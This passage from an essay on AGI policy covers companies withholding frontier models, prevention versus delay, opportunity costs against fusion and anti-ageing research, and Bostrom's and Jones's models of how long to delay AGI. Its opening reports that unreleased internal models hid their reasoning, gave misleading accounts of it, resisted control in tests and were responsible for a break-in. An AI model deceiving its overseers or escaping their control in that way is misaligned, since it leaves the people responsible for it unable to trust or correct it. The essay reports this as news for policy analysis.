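A company can also hold back a model without any law or treaty. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. They said these models were far more powerful than the public ones, were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, and others wanted to stop training new models. The interviews can't establish how common either opinion is.

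Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the July break-in supports that, since Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but the company can still use it for AI research, where any intelligence explosion would probably start.

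If a company kept AGI secret instead of selling it, ordinary firms would have little chance to adopt it, so it might barely affect productivity at first. Meanwhile, the company could gain a lead that outsiders could not measure. Keeping AGI off the market could therefore make a sudden concentration of power more likely, even if it looked like restraint from outside, unless the company also limited its own use and let independent inspectors check.

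### Prevention, delay or a different kind of change

To prevent AGI permanently, governments would have to keep stopping every capable developer as the technology became cheaper. If they capped training runs at a thousandth of the computing power that AGI would require, and better methods cut that requirement by two thirds each year, somebody could build AGI under the cap after a little over six years. Governments could lower the cap or restrict research, but they would have to watch many more people and computers. A world authority strong enough to do this forever would itself be a large and lasting change, and possibly a form of lock-in.

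Delay is much more feasible, because there are few leading developers, they depend on a handful of chip suppliers, and their data centres are hard to hide. An agreement between the United States and China could probably slow the most expensive work for several years, even if it could not last indefinitely. If only one country slowed down, the delay might be only months, depending on how close its rivals were.

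Restraint seems most likely to change what kind of turning point AGI would be. Safety standards could reduce the chance that people lose control of it. Rules about access could determine whether millions of people share its benefits or one company keeps them. An international agreement could prevent a race in which a lead of a few months decides who holds power. These measures could also do harm, since a government that can block any model in secret could keep the best ones for itself.

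## What else the money and talent could do

The opportunity cost of AGI is the value of the best alternative use of the money, people, electricity and time it takes. AGI could be a turning point and still be a poor choice if those resources would have done more good elsewhere. Whether they would have done more good elsewhere depends largely on who supplies them.

Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, asked donors for $11.9 billion for the five years from 2026. Investors spend that much on American data centres about every five days. But investors expect a return, which vaccines for poor families would not give them, so without AI most of their money would have gone into other businesses or property, or back to shareholders. The opportunity cost would be much higher if a government paid for AGI, because it could have spent the money on vaccines. Some AI money also goes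 to causes that ordinary investors ignore. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks.

Researchers are scarcer than money, since training one takes years. When someone joins an AI company, medicine is worse off if they would otherwise have designed drugs, but not if they would have traded shares. Electricity supply is also slow to expand. Data centres of all kinds used about 4% of American electricity in 2023, and they can push up prices for everybody else while utilities build new power stations. But their demand also helps to pay for new sources of energy. Microsoft and Google have agreed to buy electricity from fusion plants that have not yet been built.

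### Other possible turning points

Fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, could supply clean electricity from abundant fuel. In 2022 physicists at the National Ignition Facility in California used 2.05 megajoules of laser light to set off a reaction that released 3.15 megajoules, although the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Cheap fusion would help limit climate change. But Americans spend less than 2% of GDP on electricity, so even free power would not transform the economy unless it made new industries possible.

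Slowing ageing would probably do more good than curing any single disease, because age raises the risk of nearly all the main causes of death. The economists Andrew Scott and Martin Ellison and the biologist David Sinclair estimated in 2021 that adding one year to American life expectancy by slowing ageing would be worth $38 trillion. Yet researchers struggled for years to raise the $30 million to $50 million they wanted to test metformin, an old diabetes drug, against ageing. The drug's patent has expired, so no company would earn much from a good result. A small amount of public money could help a lot here, whatever happens to AI investment.

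Like AGI, enhanced human intelligence would help with many other problems. Parents who use IVF can already choose between embryos using genetic scores. A team led by the geneticist Shai Carmi estimated in 2019 that picking the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add only about 2.5 IQ points, though companies that sell the service have since claimed more. Editing many genes at once might do much more, but it could also harm the child, and many countries ban it. Even a brilliant child born in 2027 would be unlikely to lead a research group before 2050.

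Brain emulation means copying a particular brain into software in enough detail that the copy thinks as the original did. Scientists published a wiring map of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986 and of a fruit fly's roughly 140,000 in 2024. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. Decades after mapping the worm, scientists still could not fully predict its behaviour from the map, so a wiring map alone is not enough. If emulation worked, a copy of a skilled person could do nearly all cognitive work, so emulation would be another way to achieve AGI.

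Settling space would change little on Earth at first. The main reason to do it is that a self-sufficient colony could survive some disasters that killed everyone here. Elon Musk has said that a city on Mars would need about a million people to sustain itself.

| Project | Likely effect | People | Political feasibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | Cleaner and perhaps cheaper energy | Thousands to develop it, many more to build plants | Good | About $10 billion of private money by mid-2025, besides public projects such as ITER |
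| Longer healthy life | Very large gains in health; later retirement | Thousands of scientists and trial volunteers | Good for treating diseases, less certain for ageing itself | Tens of millions of dollars to test an old drug, often over $1 billion to develop a new one |
| Enhanced intelligence | Small with embryo selection, possibly very large with editing | Small research teams, but millions of willing parents | Poor for editing | Thousands of dollars per child for selection |
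| Brain emulation | Comparable to AGI | Probably thousands of scientists and engineers | Untested | Unknown |
| Space settlement | Slight for generations, possibly vast later | Up to a million settlers | Good for exploration, doubtful for a permanent subsidy | $100 billion to $10 trillion, by Musk's guess |

Brain emulation and strong genetic enhancement might have effects as large as AGI's, but both look much further off. Research on slowing ageing is the best candidate for extra public money, because the benefits would be large, most people would welcome them, and the early trials are cheap.

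### Would AGI help with everything else?

Many supporters of AGI reply that it should come first because it would speed up all the other projects. AGI could design reactors, search for drugs and interpret brain scans. If it did the work of millions of researchers, the gains would far outweigh a few years' delay to fusion or medicine.

The argument for concentrating on AGI is strongest where research is the slowest step, but it depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose a cure needs 20 years of research followed by 10 years of trials and production, and AGI arrives in 10 years and makes the remaining research ten times faster. If scientists keep working in the meantime, patients get the cure after 21 years, instead of 30 without AGI. If the scientists all leave to build AGI, patients get it after 22 years. But if AGI takes 30 years to arrive, leaving the research until then delays the cure from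 year 30 to year 42. Preparing for AGI outside AI research also helps. If AGI arrives in 10 years, the scientists keep working, and regulators and manufacturers halve the last stage to five years, patients get the cure after 16 years. Halving that stage saves five years, while the scientists' decade of work saves one.

The more effective AGI's drugs were, the more it could shorten trials. Suppose 10,000 older people join a trial, half of them get the drug, and 2% of those who don't get it die each year. By the usual standards of proof, doctors would need to observe about 65 deaths to detect a drug that halves the death rate, which would take about five months. To detect a 10% reduction, they would need about 2,800 deaths, which would take some 17 years if the death rate stayed constant. Even if a drug's benefit were clear within months, doctors would still have to watch for side effects that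 develop slowly.

Building things and getting people's consent are harder to speed up by thinking. Even a perfectly designed reactor needs a site, a licence and thousands of tonnes of steel and concrete. Efficient launches to Mars are possible only about every 26 months. AGI could tell parents which genes to edit, but they might refuse. If they agreed, their children would still take two decades to grow up.

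These limits also weaken the case for building AI only for medicine. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI should advance faster because of what it could do for people alive today. In a comment below the post, its author points out that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI scanners, which also depended on industries such as large-scale helium liquefaction. General AI could help build such industries, but a program that only finds drugs could not. This is a good argument that AGI would eventually help with most things, provided people keep control of it.

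### The case against AGI as a goal

Some AI researchers think their field should not aim at AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that pursuing AGI makes it harder to choose good research goals. People who use the term assume that they want the same thing. The goal's vagueness makes claims of progress hard to refute, and technical language hides political choices about which abilities matter. Because a general system is supposed to do everything, developers can put off deciding what a tool is for. The goal also leaves out the communities and experts whose work the system would change.

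Their remaining objection, the "goal lottery", is the most relevant to opportunity cost. Researchers often pursue a goal because of money, fashion or luck rather than its merits. Neural networks became popular again in the 2010s partly because chips suited to them were widely available. Before that, most of the field had neglected them for decades while companies invested heavily in expert systems, which followed rules people wrote by hand. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many of them, and let more disciplines and communities help choose them. This could mean spreading computing power more evenly instead of devoting most of it to AGI.

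They consider the objection that AGI only needs a better definition, such as Google DeepMind's graded levels. They answer that people value AGI as a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word attracts hype however carefully it is defined. If the field must have one overall aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is a worthier aim than AGI but no more specific. Their best evidence is the history of neural networks, which shows that a field can neglect its most productive idea for decades. These arguments don't make AGI less likely to be a turning point, because achieving a badly chosen goal can still change the world.

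Many of their colleagues seem to share their priorities. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) reports that 77% of the 475 respondents to a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that just over half of respondents were in North America and about two thirds worked in academia, so company researchers had little weight in the result. Respondents could also choose the first option and still want AGI once its risks were acceptable, so the 77% are not all opponents of AGI.

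Salvaggio, who helped write the paper on AGI as a goal, would rather have tools for specific problems than wait for a general system to solve them. He warns against burning more energy now in the hope that AGI will work out how to fix the climate. The best-known such tool is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which won two of its developers a share of a Nobel Prize. It cannot run a company or resist being switched off, so it does not pose most of the dangers of AGI.

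The Forum post predicts that AlphaFold will matter much less for human health than general agents would, and argues that the same abilities make those agents both useful and dangerous. General models produced the most famous mathematical results of 2026, which supports the claim about usefulness. The claim about danger is too strong, because a laboratory could let a general model propose experiments without giving it money, robots or unrestricted internet access. The laboratory would lose some of the benefit but avoid much of the risk.

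### What a delay would cost

Delaying AGI also has a downside, because people might die whom it could have saved. How much that matters depends on whether future people count, or only those alive now.

Nick Bostrom examined the question in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). On his more cautious estimate, the galaxies around ours could support so many people that each second of delay in settling them loses about 100 trillion potential lives. That sounds like a reason to hurry, but Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about safety. A delay loses a few years out of a future that could last billions, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth

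0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years of delay

The Forum post rejects this reasoning for AI. It argues that nobody can predict effects over billions of years, and that an AI that killed everyone might then build its own civilization, a point MacAskill also makes. The post therefore weighs the people AI might kill against the living people it might save. It supports a one-year delay if that would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to cut it by one.

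A rough calculation gives the same answers. About 62 million people die each year, out of a little over 8 billion. If AGI ended all deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. AGI could not save everyone at once, so a smaller reduction would be enough.

Bostrom now makes a detailed case from the interests of living people in Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since everyone alive will die without some medical breakthrough. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching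 it at once raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. Nearly all of this tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If success gave people 60 years instead, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom also accepts that most people value extra years less the more they already have. Few would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die on the spot.

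The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In his basic model, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

- **p₀** is the risk that an immediate launch would kill everyone.
- **r** is how fast safety work reduces that risk. If it falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105.
- **m₀** is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40.
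- **m₁** is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years. Both delays end when the risk reaches about 19%, because after that the expected deaths from waiting outweigh the gain in safety. Slower progress in reducing the risk can favour an earlier launch. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting reduces it too little to justify any delay, even when it starts at 50%.

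Future people can enter the model through one more number, *k*, the value of all their lives compared with the lives that a successful launch would give everyone now alive. Suppose that a catastrophe would destroy this value and that a delay would not reduce it. The best time to launch is then when the remaining risk, *p*, satisfies

p × (m₀ + r + k × r × e^(m₀t)) = m₀ − m₁

With k = 0 this is Bostrom's formula again. The table gives the best delay if the risk falls by 10% a year.

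| Starting risk | Only people now alive count | Future people count as much in total (k = 1) | Future people count 100 times as much (k = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 38 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 7 years | 56 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 17 years | 67 years |

In the 56-year case, the risk at launch is below 0.1%, but three quarters of the people now alive have died. If only living people count, someone who thinks the risk is 5% and someone who thinks it is 50% disagree by about nine years on how long to wait. Giving future people a weight of 100 changes either person's answer by decades. Even a weight of a million would justify a wait of only about 170 years at a starting risk of 20%, because by then research would have removed nearly all the risk. The example assumes that safety researchers never run out of ideas and that nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime.

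Bostrom's more elaborate models allow for uneven progress. He expects safety research to advance fastest once developers have a system capable of AGI that they can study, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He had planned a companion analysis that counts future people, but he warns in a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he may never write it.

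The mathematician Olle Häggström finds that omission alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that most people want more than extra years for themselves and would be horrified by an offer of very long life that carried a high risk of killing everyone. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. The objection is serious because a developer would be choosing for everyone, unlike a patient who chooses surgery for himself. But a long delay also harms people who have not agreed to it, above all the old and the sick.

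### Growth against risk

Longer life accounts for most of the benefit in Bostrom's models. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk people should accept for higher incomes as well as longer life. He considers AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. The largest acceptable risk depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, but when γ is 2 or 3, well-being approaches a ceiling however much consumption rises.

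| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or more, people who already live comfortably should not risk much for wealth, however much AI could create. They should risk far more for longer lives, because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both reduce the chance of dying, and an extra year of life loses value more slowly than an extra dollar. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so they could reasonably accept more risk than rich people.

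In Jones's model, giving future people much more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI, depending on whether AI reduces the death rate. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. If AI halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer. Jones compares using AI with never using it, while *Astronomical Waste* compares settling space sooner with settling it later, so their conclusions need not conflict. If people could wait for safer AI, future generations could have the longer lives without the 91% risk. Jones acknowledges that such a delay may be best.

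Money could also shorten the wait. American policymakers typically value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the cases it considers, even if future generations count for nothing. For the United States, that would be more than $300 billion a year. Jones's central case gives 15.8% of GDP, assuming that the risk is 1%, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The result depends heavily on how much safety such sums would buy, which nobody knows. In Bostrom's basic model with a starting risk of 20%, if extra research made the risk fall by 50% a year instead of 10%,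 the best delay would rise from eight months to about two and a half years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 3%.
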